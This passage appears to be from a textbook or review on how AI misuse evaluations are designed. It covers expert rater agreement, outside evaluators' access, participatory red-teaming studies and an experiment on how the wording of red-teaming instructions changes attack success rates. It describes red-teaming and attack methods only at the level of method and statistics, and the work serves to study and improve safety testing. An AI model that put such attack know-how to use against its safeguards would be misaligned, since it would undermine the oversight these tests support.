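Evaluators often treat expert ratings as ground truth. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested that assumption in mental health. They studied the safety of chatbot advice rather than deliberate misuse, but judging the two poses similar problems. They collected 360 responses from four models to invented messages about conditions such as depression and psychosis. After a 90-minute calibration session, three certified psychiatrists independently rated every response on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale.

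The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. Suppose psychiatrist $j$ gives response $i$ the rating

$$x_{ij} = \mu + q_i + r_j + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $q_i$ is how much better or worse the response is than average, $r_j$ is the psychiatrist's general leniency, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including a psychiatrist's particular reaction to one response. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the responses:

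$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that ratings differ only because the responses do, and a value of 0 means that ratings are unrelated to the response being rated. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087, for whether the model made its limitations clear, to 0.295, for active listening. The value for severity of potential harm was 0.186. With all the qualities pooled, the value was 0.269, so about 27% of the variance in ratings came from differences between responses.

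Averaging several raters makes the result more stable. If one rater has an intraclass correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

This formula gives 0.525 for the three psychiatrists together. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.70 for AI evaluation. By the same formula, reaching that minimum would take seven such psychiatrists for the pooled ratings and 25 for the ratings of how clearly a model stated its limitations.

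Hiring 25 psychiatrists would still not settle what their average rating means. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they gave high marks for stating limitations only if the model explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Another accepted any response that did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a response 4 out of 5, the first gave it 2 in 96% of cases, and the average of 3 reflects neither standard. The definition is at fault because the two psychiatrists used it to measure different things.

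Low agreement can also result from careless raters or unclear instructions. The statistic also falls when the responses are all about equally good, because raters then have little real difference to detect. The interviews rule out a simple misunderstanding over limitations, but the harm ratings are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe every scale as running from 1 for worst to 5 for best, yet they later read the strictest psychiatrist's average of 4.73 for severity as a sign of greater perceived harm. If 5 meant best, this psychiatrist thought the responses safe but inadequate. The claim that experts disagree most when the stakes are highest is based on a gap that is statistically significant but small. On a five-point scale, ratings deviated from one another by an average of 0.598 points on suicide and 0.461 on attention disorders.

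Experts can agree on dangerous subjects. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, in which pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings only 48% of the time on detecting risk and 36% on responding to it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later study of the same test, reports a reliability of about 0.77 among clinicians. The papers use different statistics, so their figures don't show how much agreement improved, but the later figure is well above any the three psychiatrists achieved.

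High agreement doesn't prove validity either. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions before rating may produce conformity rather than independent judgement. Replacing the experts with an automated judge doesn't guarantee valid ratings. In the early suicide-risk test, an automated judge gave the best rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians, and never gave the worst. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) also found automated judges unreliable on safety, and suggests they lack the necessary expertise.

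Test builders sometimes remove or rewrite items that experts disagree about. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project on medical AI, physicians reviewed the tasks, and a panel re-examined the 6.4% that the model had failed five times. If the panel could not agree on an item, the team removed or rewrote it. Some of those items were no doubt badly written, but in a misuse test the same rule would tend to remove hard and contested cases, which may be the ones a decision depends on.

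In the dispute over the biosecurity transcripts, as in the psychiatrists' dispute, the experts were judging different things. Google's experts considered whether the information was public, Sanderford whether it was enough to act on, and Hanke whether the strategies were realistic, so all of them could be right about the same conversation. An evaluator could ask each expert to rate separately how accurate the information is, how available it is elsewhere and how useful it would be to a specified attacker, and then publish how closely the experts agreed on each. Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting reliability in every study and having experts state their standards before they rate anything. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, though he chose the papers to illustrate likely failures rather than to represent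 the field.

### Who gets recruited and what they can see

The Times describes the experts whom AI companies hire to test for catastrophic risks as a small group. If several developers consult the same few people, their evaluations will share blind spots, and agreement between the evaluations is weaker evidence than it looks. The pool is even smaller when the relevant knowledge is classified, because only people with a security clearance can do the testing and few others can check it.

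Confidentiality agreements also make experts' findings hard to check. Relman would not name the model he tested because he had signed an agreement with its maker, so nobody else can repeat his test. Nor can they assess the safeguards he said the company added afterwards, which he considered insufficient. Paid experts can still criticise the industry in public, as did Relman, who worked for one developer, and Esvelt, who has consulted for two. However, the developer chooses whom to hire and usually what to publish. Experts who take their findings to a newspaper are also a selected group, and are probably more worried than their colleagues.

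Even the right experts can miss a danger if they don't see enough of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can often only send questions and read answers. If the developer leaves the safeguards on, refusals may hide what the model can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

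| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send questions and read answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words | Substantial | Large gains in capability |
| 3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

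The main objection to giving evaluators deep access to a model is security. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version without safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can provide tools for studying the model remotely without handing over its weights. They also suggest temporary accounts, activity logs, secure reading rooms and staff screening, which other industries use.

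This answer is plausible, but it relies largely on analogy with other industries. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technical tools are still too slow or burdensome for reliable large-scale use. Screening and confidentiality agreements also shrink the pool of experts and make the results harder to check. But domain experts may get much of the benefit without the riskiest kinds of access. A virologist has little use for a model's internal data, but would learn much more from three weeks with a version that doesn't refuse than from three days with one that does. Developers can offer that kind of access without letting anyone copy the weights.

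### Checking that the right experts took part

A reader can start with a report's claim, work out which expertise the threat model requires, and look for evidence that people with that expertise took part.

| Claim | Expertise it requires | What the report should show |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Specialists in the exact subject, working with people skilled at using AI | Their fields and experience, how long they had, and whether safeguards were off |
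| Novices gain little | Real novices as participants, with experts to design and judge the tasks | How the evaluators defined and screened novices |
| An attack plan would or would not work | Specialists in every stage of the plan | Which stages each judge assessed, and how well the judges agreed before discussion |
| Safeguards hold | People skilled at attacking AI models, with subject experts to judge what gets through | Who did each job, and what access they had |

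The attacker in the threat model matters as much as the subject when choosing experts. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which the users who caused concern were scientists. Experienced scientists are the right people to probe the model for threats like these because they resemble the attacker. If the attacker is a novice, they should serve on the judging panel instead.

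Reports on human red-teaming often state the expertise required. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the expertise required in instructions for people ranges from highly specialised degrees to some experience of red-teaming, and that instructions for automated testers mention expertise less often. However, a job title or a headcount is not enough to show how experienced the reviewers are. The 160 physicians who reviewed tasks for *SafeMed-R1* came from 14 specialties, but 47% of them were in their first or second year of residency.

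## Involving the people a misuse would harm

A panel of fully qualified testers can include nobody who has experienced the misuse it is testing for. Participatory red-teaming tries to fix this by having members of affected groups do some of the testing. Its advocates claim that people who are targets of harassment, stereotyping, fraud or intimate-image abuse recognise misuse that other testers either don't think of or don't count as harm.

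This claim covers two separate effects. Suppose a share $w_k$ of all attempts goes to misuse of kind $k$, and judges count a share $a_k$ of those attempts as successful. The attack success rate is then

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_k w_k a_k.$$

Affected people could change the scenarios by trying kinds of misuse that others overlook, which alters the weights $w_k$. They could also change the judgments, which alters $a_k$ even if the conversations stay the same. An evaluator who doubts the judgments can ask new people to rate the old conversations. But a scenario nobody thought of has zero weight, so new ratings cannot correct for its absence.

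### Who counts a response as harmful

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, made an early controlled attempt to measure both effects. They had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations and 286 people judge the results, and some did both. All participants lived in the United States and worked in English. The instructions for each conversation named a rule for the attacker to make the chatbot break. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women.

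Members of the targeted group normally judged these conversations. For comparison, the researchers also collected judgments from people outside the group. The table gives the share of conversations in which judges thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Judges outside the group | Judges inside the group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 40–41% | 50% | Yes |
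| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | No |

For hate speech, the choice of judge changed the result by about ten percentage points, enough to reverse a comparison between two models judged by different kinds of people. For stereotypes, the gap could easily be due to chance. The paper also combines the two rules, but its combined figures for outsiders are unreliable. The text gives 30% and the tables give 38% and 39%, all lower than the outsiders' rate for either rule alone.

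The evidence for a difference on hate speech is probably somewhat weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Only 17% of the hate speech conversations had judges of both kinds, so the result mostly compares ratings of different conversations. Each judge also rated dozens of conversations on average, but a simple test of proportions treats every rating as independent.

The judges' written reasons suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to excuse a response with a disclaimer. An evaluator who replaced all the outsiders with members would therefore gain some objections but lose others.

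Whether the higher rate is more valid depends on how harm is defined. If the construct is speech that demeans a group in the eyes of its members, their judgment is close to being the criterion. If the construct is violation of a written policy, group members have no automatic authority as judges, and the stricter rating may be wrong. Weidinger and colleagues argue that lived experience is a form of expertise, and also that affected communities have the more legitimate claim to judge offences against them. Statistics can't settle the second argument because it is about who ought to decide.

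One objection is that members of a community disagree with each other, as the judges in this study did. Across all the rules, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. To handle disagreements, the researchers added an arbitration step. If two judges' ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third person with the same kind of expertise or group membership read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings instead of averaging them, so that minority views stayed visible.

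Arbitrators often found that the dispute was about the meaning of a single term, such as whether a fictional story can "promote" hate. A clearer rule might resolve disputes like this, including the one between the psychiatrists over what counts as stating limitations. Other disputes are about values, and no rewording would resolve them. Arbitration helps distinguish the two kinds, but it adds only one person's judgment, and another arbitrator might have decided differently.

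Broad groups also hide differences within them. The chatbot's failures depended on combinations of race and gender, and neither explained them alone. It was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which tests that treated women as one group could have missed. But narrower groups are harder to recruit, and the researchers found fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than they had planned.

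### Who thinks of the attack

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether members of a group are better at attacking it. Members made half of the attacks on each group, and outsiders made the other half. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders. They got it to break at least one rule of any kind in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study could have missed a real one. The reported p-value of 0.10 for the second difference implies a range from members doing about one point worse to 13 points better.

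The experiment provides even less evidence about whether members think of different scenarios, because the instructions specified the rule, the target and the way of using the chatbot, leaving attackers to decide on a topic and what to say. Success rates also don't show whether two sets of attacks exposed the same weaknesses. The researchers had expected members' attacks to be more realistic because members know the tropes that real harassers use, but success rates don't measure realism, since a realistic attack can fail.

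Participants had more freedom in a South Korean study by Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. The 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans call these universities by the derogatory word *jibangdae* and consider their graduates less able. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a familiar chatbot to produce harmful content about people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

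Many of the scenarios came from participants' own lives. One private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and wrote a scene in which a parent privately disparages a tutor after an interview. Others wrote about job interviews, blind dates and meals with condescending relatives. A foreign safety tester probably wouldn't think of these scenes, though a graduate of a Seoul university might.

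Participants also marked responses as harmful that contained no open abuse. The researchers sorted the 139 instances of harmful behaviour that participants had marked into seven types. In 35 instances the chatbot assumed that regional universities were inferior, and in 27 it presented discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. These two types make up almost half of the total, and a filter that looks for insults would probably miss many of them. But some participants rated statistical arguments about their universities as safe, because they thought their own discomfort did not prove that the response was harmful.

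The study can't show that outsiders would have missed these harms, because no outsiders did the same task. Participants also judged their own attacks and took pride in succeeding, so they had a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. The researchers had asked applicants to describe bad experiences with the stereotype, which probably selected people who were especially alert to it. Some of the harms are also not misuse. Someone who asks for fair advice and receives a prejudiced answer has not misused the chatbot, unlike someone who asks it to write a humiliating post about a classmate.

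Twenty people are too few to estimate how often a model fails, or to show that members of a group find more failures than others do, but one person is enough to show that a scenario exists. An evaluator could collect scenarios from a small group of affected people and then measure the failure rate with many more attempts, made by anyone.

Language raises the same problem. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. One interviewee described asking a model in English and Chinese whether using a mobile phone for long periods would damage their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic about going blind, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another, who had worked on Korean hate speech, argued that a multilingual test is not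 necessarily multicultural, since a phrase that is natural in English can be strange in Korean. These are anecdotes, but they suggest a weakness in translated tests. A list of English fraud scenarios translated into Korean would still describe frauds common in English-speaking countries.

Opening a test to the public doesn't ensure that it covers harms to particular groups. In August 2023, participants at DEF CON, a hacker convention, tested eight models over three days. Weidinger and colleagues sorted a sample of these conversations by topic, along with a sample from their own testing. Only about 7% of the DEF CON conversations fell under racism, gender bias or hatred of demographic groups, compared with about 51% of their own. The most common DEF CON topics were AI training and private data. The difference is probably due more to the instructions than to the participants, because the researchers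 had told many of their own testers to target particular demographic groups in their tests.

The same comparison included conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable. These were mostly about everyday topics such as advice and computer code, and none of the red-teaming exercises fully overlapped with them. User complaints are a useful check on accidental harm but a poor guide to misuse, because someone who uses a chatbot to write threatening messages has no reason to flag the conversation, and the recipient never sees it.

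### How teams decide whom to consult

The interview studies suggest that testing teams seldom seek out affected people, even though these people may be able to add scenarios. All 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had backgrounds in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. They tended to assess risks to people in general, leaving open the question of "risk for whom". Eight had people check at least some of the results, but most interviewees had no particular criterion for choosing the checkers. One described his checkers as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English.

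Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, so they usually adopted someone else's list of harms too. One author included mostly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. His ranking may be sensible, but people who have dealt with fabricated stories about themselves might have ranked the harms differently.

Consultation doesn't help much if the team discards what it hears. One interviewee's team, building a dataset about stigmatised groups, asked people about stigmas and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This filter may have removed some irrelevant entries, but it may also have removed stigmas that nobody on the team would have thought of, which consultation is meant to find.

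*Organization Matters* describes similar habits among 17 practitioners in China. Asked whom their tests were meant to protect, interviewees gave answers that included people who trust others too easily, teenagers, and "only consumers" of the company's platform. One company included users in its red team, but it chose aggressive users to play attackers, not people whom an attack might harm. Two other interviewees tested models against lists of forbidden words. One list, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, had four to five thousand entries, but testing against a list that long can still miss an insult that contains none of the words.

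Experts often stood in for the people affected, with mixed results. Psychologists advising one team on a therapy chatbot recommended standard questionnaires. These worked in clinics but confused or annoyed people when a chatbot administered them, so the team shortened them. Another company surveyed users and found that older people who had once received false information through its technology were unlikely to trust it again. An expert checking messages for accuracy might not think to measure this loss of trust.

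Objections can achieve less when they come late in development. Many interviewees said that red-teaming began only after developers had built the product, and some said it happened just before release. One manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. If affected people joined at that stage, their findings would meet the same resistance, and they would have less power than employees to insist on changes.

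Neither study shows how often leading AI developers consult affected groups. Only three of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees came from industry, and interviewees recommended some of the other participants in *Organization Matters*. But the studies' examples support the objection that participation may be token. A developer can answer this objection by reporting more than how many community members attended a workshop. It can publish which scenarios came from affected people, which of their suggestions the team rejected and why, and whether affected people's judgments changed the score or the product.

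### What testing does to the testers

Participatory red-teaming asks people to provoke a machine into insulting them, and Kim and colleagues measured the effect with questionnaires before and after the task. They report the size of each change as

$$d = \frac{\text{average change}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}}.$$

On this measure, distress rose by 1.08 and negative feelings by 1.00, both large effects. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma ($d = 0.71$), and their esteem for their group fell by 0.47. The last result is fragile because its p-value was 0.049 and the researchers tested several outcomes. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly, though a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest change.

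Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a sense that personal achievement was out of reach. Yet 14 of the 20 participants thought 45 minutes was too short, and most said they were willing to take part again. Some felt proud to use a painful experience to protect others. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from attacks on the participants' own identity rather than from offensive text in general. The researchers also didn't track how long the distress lasted.

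Testers' distress matters for the validity of the measurement as well as for their welfare. Several participants treated the chatbot's answers as the opinion of society, and one said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me". Some began to accept what the chatbot said about them. A tester who comes to believe an insult may stop marking it as harmful, and the score will then understate the harm.

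Protecting testers can also affect the measurement. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested that the task might harm them. This was the right decision, but the sample may have lacked the people with the worst experiences. An evaluator could invite such people to describe scenarios, with support, and leave the attacks to others. A person can contribute scenarios or judgments without provoking the model.

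The researchers also monitored participants for distress, gave full pay to anyone who stopped early, and followed the task with a breathing exercise and a debriefing. They did not test which of these measures helped. In their study, participants succeeded only when the chatbot said something demeaning, though some took comfort in failed attacks. The researchers suggest that future studies count safe responses as achievements too.

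Commercial testers often have less protection. Most of the companies described in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support. At one, a tester said, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after male testers became uncomfortable or left. This rests mainly on one woman's account, but it shows how a team can be diverse without being participatory. The managers chose women because they seemed less likely to quit, not for their views on sexual abuse. Outsiders have trouble finding out how common such arrangements are because non-disclosure agreements hide much of the work, as *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) points out.

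The law rules out some tests. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, and wanting to test a model is not necessarily a defence. A tester who tries to make an image generator produce such material cannot succeed without creating it. Evaluators can examine the training data or test whether the model refuses related but lawful requests, but both give only indirect evidence. A report may therefore omit a success rate for this kind of abuse because of a legal limit, and the omission does not show that the model is safe. Even where the law would allow the work, exposure to the material can do lasting damage. Kim and colleagues cite research in which content moderators who reviewed such material had symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, at levels comparable to those of emergency workers.

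Companies' terms of use can also block lawful tests. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees said that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access after flagging its red-teaming as a violation. A community organisation that tested a commercial model without the developer's agreement would run the same risk and would probably find it harder than a university to regain access.

### From harassment to fraud, cyberattacks and biology

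The experimental evidence covers hate speech and stereotypes, and how far it applies to other misuses depends on how much of the attack the victim sees. In harassment, the victim sees the abuse. A fraud victim also has to be persuaded, and may remember how the criminal won their trust, which story they believed and when they became suspicious. Fraud victims could therefore plausibly add realistic scenarios and judge whether a model's message would have convinced them. An organisation that supports victims might contribute even more, because it hears about many cases, while each victim usually knows only one. Victims of intimate-image abuse know how an image spread and what harm it did, although they may not know which tool made it.

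Victims of cyberattacks only sometimes see the method used against them. An employee who answered a deceptive email saw part of it, and could help much as a fraud victim could. But if the attackers exploited a software flaw, the staff may have noticed nothing until the systems stopped working. In that case, hospital staff, for example, could still tell an evaluator which failures would endanger patients and how long the hospital could manage without its records. That knowledge belongs in the threat model, where it can help evaluators decide which targets a test should include. Security specialists should judge whether a model's code would work.

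Victims can contribute least to tests of biological misuse. Almost everyone is a potential victim of an epidemic, so there is seldom a distinct group to consult, and surviving an infection doesn't teach a person how to make a pathogen. Victims' reactions to a laboratory protocol also have no bearing on whether it works. Weidinger and colleagues matched judges to each rule, using medical professionals for medical rules and fact-checkers for rules about public information. By the same principle, virologists would judge a laboratory protocol.

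The public still has a legitimate say in how much biological risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Some groups may also know about weaknesses that laboratory scientists overlook, such as a community's reasons for distrusting a vaccination campaign. These contributions affect which harms evaluators study and how developers respond to results, but they would not make a score a better measure of whether the model can help someone produce a pathogen.

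## Writing the instructions and setting the scope

Red-teamers' findings depend partly on what their instructions tell them to look for, and outsiders often can't see those instructions. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six prominent exercises, five run by AI companies and one at the DEF CON convention, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming involves. A few exercises had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but more had a broad one, such as "harmful" behaviour. The organisers of three exercises published no examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found, and no organiser disclosed the full cost. The researchers worked only from public reports, so companies may have done more in private.

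Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming ill-structured and describe a trade-off in writing instructions. Specific instructions steer testers towards problems the organiser already expects. Vague ones avoid this, but may produce findings with little relevance to real use. Vague instructions don't guarantee variety either. In one of the six exercises they discuss, testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk because it was an easy way to get harmful answers. Yet all six revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so fixed lists of questions would not fully replace red-teams.

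Their remedy is a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. For example, organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, what would count as success, and whether the testers' resources match the adversary's. The threat model should already describe the adversary's resources.

### An experiment on wording

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a later study that Feffer also led, tested how much instructions matter. The researchers first reviewed 228 exercises and methods (38 manual, 190 automated) and found thirteen ways in which instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how specific the subject is, how long the instructions are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system under attack, permitted actions, the tester's role, the method of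 evaluation, the format of reports, resource limits, whether people work at the same time, and incentives. One set of instructions told people only to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a risk and divided it into subcategories.

The researchers took five real sets of instructions written for people and had an AI model rewrite each one for different risks. The risks fell into three areas: physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, meaning people's ability to make decisions and control their own work. Within each area, the instructions named the risk at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad level was "physical harm", the intermediate level was loss of life, and the specific level added a request for instructions for making a particular toxin. Combining the five originals with three areas and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions.

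The same AI model then used each set to write 100 attacks. An automated procedure refined these attacks and tried them on five target models with downloadable weights. A different AI model judged the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
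|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad risk | 0.192 | 0.146 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| Intermediate risk | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Specific risk | 0.153 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.173 |
| Short | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.243 | 0.180 |
| Medium length | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| Long | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.232 | 0.192 |
| With examples | 0.253 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 0.217 |
| Without examples | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.191 | 0.144 |
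| With definitions of harm | 0.158 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Without definitions of harm | 0.192 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.187 |

The study reports that broad and specific risks produced more successes than intermediate ones, and that short and long instructions did better than medium ones. Adding examples increased success, while adding definitions reduced it. All four differences were statistically significant overall, but only the advantage of examples appeared in every area of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell steadily as the risk became more specific, and the overall rise at the specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm, the area closest to concerns about weapons, longer instructions did better at each step and definitions made almost no difference.

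The researchers suggest that a specific request can trigger a model's refusals where the model has strong protections. This fits the results for the largest target, GLM-5.2, where success on physical harm fell from 0.139 at the broad level to 0.053 at the specific level. But the subject changed along with the specificity. In the autonomy area, for example, the intermediate level was infringement of copyright and other intellectual property, and the specific level was reproducing a long passage from a novel. Each area had only one intermediate risk and one specific example, so a different example might have reversed the trend.

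### Comparing instructions with models

The researchers also asked whether the choice of risk matters as much as the choice of model. They answered in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Their statistical model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{instruction properties} + u_{\text{area}} + u_{\text{template}} + u_{\text{model}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that an attack succeeds and each $u$ is an adjustment for a particular area of harm, template or target model. The adjustments for areas had a standard deviation of 0.214, and those for models had one of 0.273. A shift of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{0.214} \approx 1.24$ for a change of area and $e^{0.273} \approx 1.31$ for a change of model. If attacks succeed 17% of the time, these shifts would raise the rate to about 20% and 21% respectively.

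On these figures, the choice of which harm to test affects the result almost as much as the choice of which model to test. However, this comparison depends heavily on which models are in the study. The original five were fairly similar. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that resisted attacks much better, the standard deviation for models rose from 0.273 to 1.742, and a shift of one standard deviation at the higher figure multiplies the odds by about 5.7. An evaluator comparing a weakly protected model with a strongly protected one should therefore expect the choice of model to matter far more than it did among the original five.

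### Whether the wording caused the differences

The researchers assigned the area of harm and the level of specificity, but left the examples and definitions as they were in the original templates. The table shows how few combinations there were.

| Source of template | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a Korean university | 73 | No | No |
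| Gray Swan, a security company | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The apparent effect of examples thus comes from comparing two templates with three others, and the same is true of definitions. Any other difference between the templates being compared could explain either effect. The Meta template, for example, limits messages to 30 words and tells testers to avoid clearly offensive language. Some of the opening prompts that the AI attacker wrote from it were hardly attacks, including "I'm feeling really maxed out." If that template produced weak attacks for reasons unrelated to its definitions, the comparison would still attribute the weakness to the definitions. The evidence about examples and definitions is therefore observational, even though it comes from a simulation. The evidence about length has a similar problem, because the researchers measured length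 after the rewriting, and it partly reflects the original template.

Running thousands of attacks does not make up for having only five templates. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model writing the instructions and attacks, the effects of examples ($p = 0.083$) and definitions ($p = 0.182$) were no longer significant in their main test. Both effects became highly significant when the researchers removed the adjustment for templates, on the grounds that it overlapped with the two properties. But without that adjustment, differences attributed to examples and definitions might be due to the templates as a whole. In a separate analysis with the frontier model as the target, length had no significant effect ($p = 0.328$), although it had been the strongest predictor in the main experiment.

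Human testers may also react differently. Language models can be sensitive to meaningless details of a prompt, such as formatting. A person might ignore these details, ask the organiser what a vague phrase means, or get bored with a long document. The study included no human testers, and the researchers present it as a reason to run experiments with people rather than a substitute for them. Such an experiment could also fix the remaining weakness by adding and removing examples within the same instructions and randomly assigning testers to versions.

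The AI judge adds further uncertainty, since another judge could have scored the same responses differently. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates also have problems of their own, including that a higher rate does not mean testers found more kinds of misuse. Examples might raise the rate by encouraging an attacker to repeat one effective idea. An organiser who rewrote instructions only to increase the success rate could end up with a narrower test.

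The argument for publishing instructions largely holds despite these weaknesses. An evaluator who asked only about physical harm has no direct evidence about fraud, whichever wording works best. The study recommends disclosing the instructions along with the results, or describing them on the thirteen dimensions if the full text could help an attacker. Readers could then tell whether an evaluation produced few findings because the model is resistant to misuse or because the assignment was narrow.

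### Time, money and forbidden actions

Testers also need enough time to attempt the misuse. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, members of the public and paid online workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while the red-teaming of two models lasted six to seven months. The testers with little time may never have tried the more complex risks. Adding more testers for 50 minutes each would not necessarily help, because none of them could develop an attack that takes a week.

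Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, compares two ways to use 50 hours of testing. Fifty testers could spend an hour each trying many kinds of attack, or five experts could spend ten hours each on a single kind. The broad plan covers more of the possible attacks. The deep plan produces harder attacks, which evaluators need to distinguish between models that all resist the easy ones. The chapter recommends deciding in advance which categories to cover, how many attacks each needs, how difficult they should be and how to score them.

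For automated attackers, the budget is usually a number of queries. The refinement procedure in the framing experiment, for example, was designed to stop after 20. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability $q$ of exposing a failure. The probability that $n$ attempts expose it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 1%, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of finding the failure, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts. If $q$ is one in a million, reaching 95% takes about three million attempts.

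*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses similar reasoning to calculate how much a clean result should change people's beliefs. An audit of eight sets of tests found that they were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The paper extends its calculation to attackers who learn from each failure, who can do better than independent attempts. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently the procedure would turn out on a safe model and a dangerous one, so a method with a high success rate is poor evidence if it would get nearly the same rate on both.

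Payment affects which attacks testers choose. In the exercises the framing study reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work, and some competitions also rewarded performance. Suppose a tester can get an insulting reply in ten minutes but needs five hours to get help with an elaborate fraud. If both earn the same bonus, the tester can earn 30 bonuses for insults in the time it takes to earn one for fraud. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identified harms makes testers repeat familiar attacks. One alternative is to pay more for important discoveries, although in 2024 Weidinger and colleagues knew of no one who had tried this with people testing generative AI.

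Scoring rules can have the same effect as payment. At least one competition gave no points to attacks that exceeded a set number of turns, which encourages efficiency but discourages the slow approach a patient criminal might take. In an early exercise, Anthropic told testers to keep each conversation to one topic. Such rules make results easier to compare, but this one excludes attacks that depend on changing the subject.

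Some prohibitions are necessary, but organisers can often write them so that testers still record what they found. Gray Swan's instructions for a test of computer systems forbade testers to delete data or shut down services but asked them to document whether they could have done so. Where this is impossible, Feffer and colleagues recommend that the report identify significant risks the team knowingly left untested. Otherwise, readers may take the absence of findings as reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against this, noting that flaws often escape detection when red-teams have limited access or resources.

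### Estimating what the testers missed

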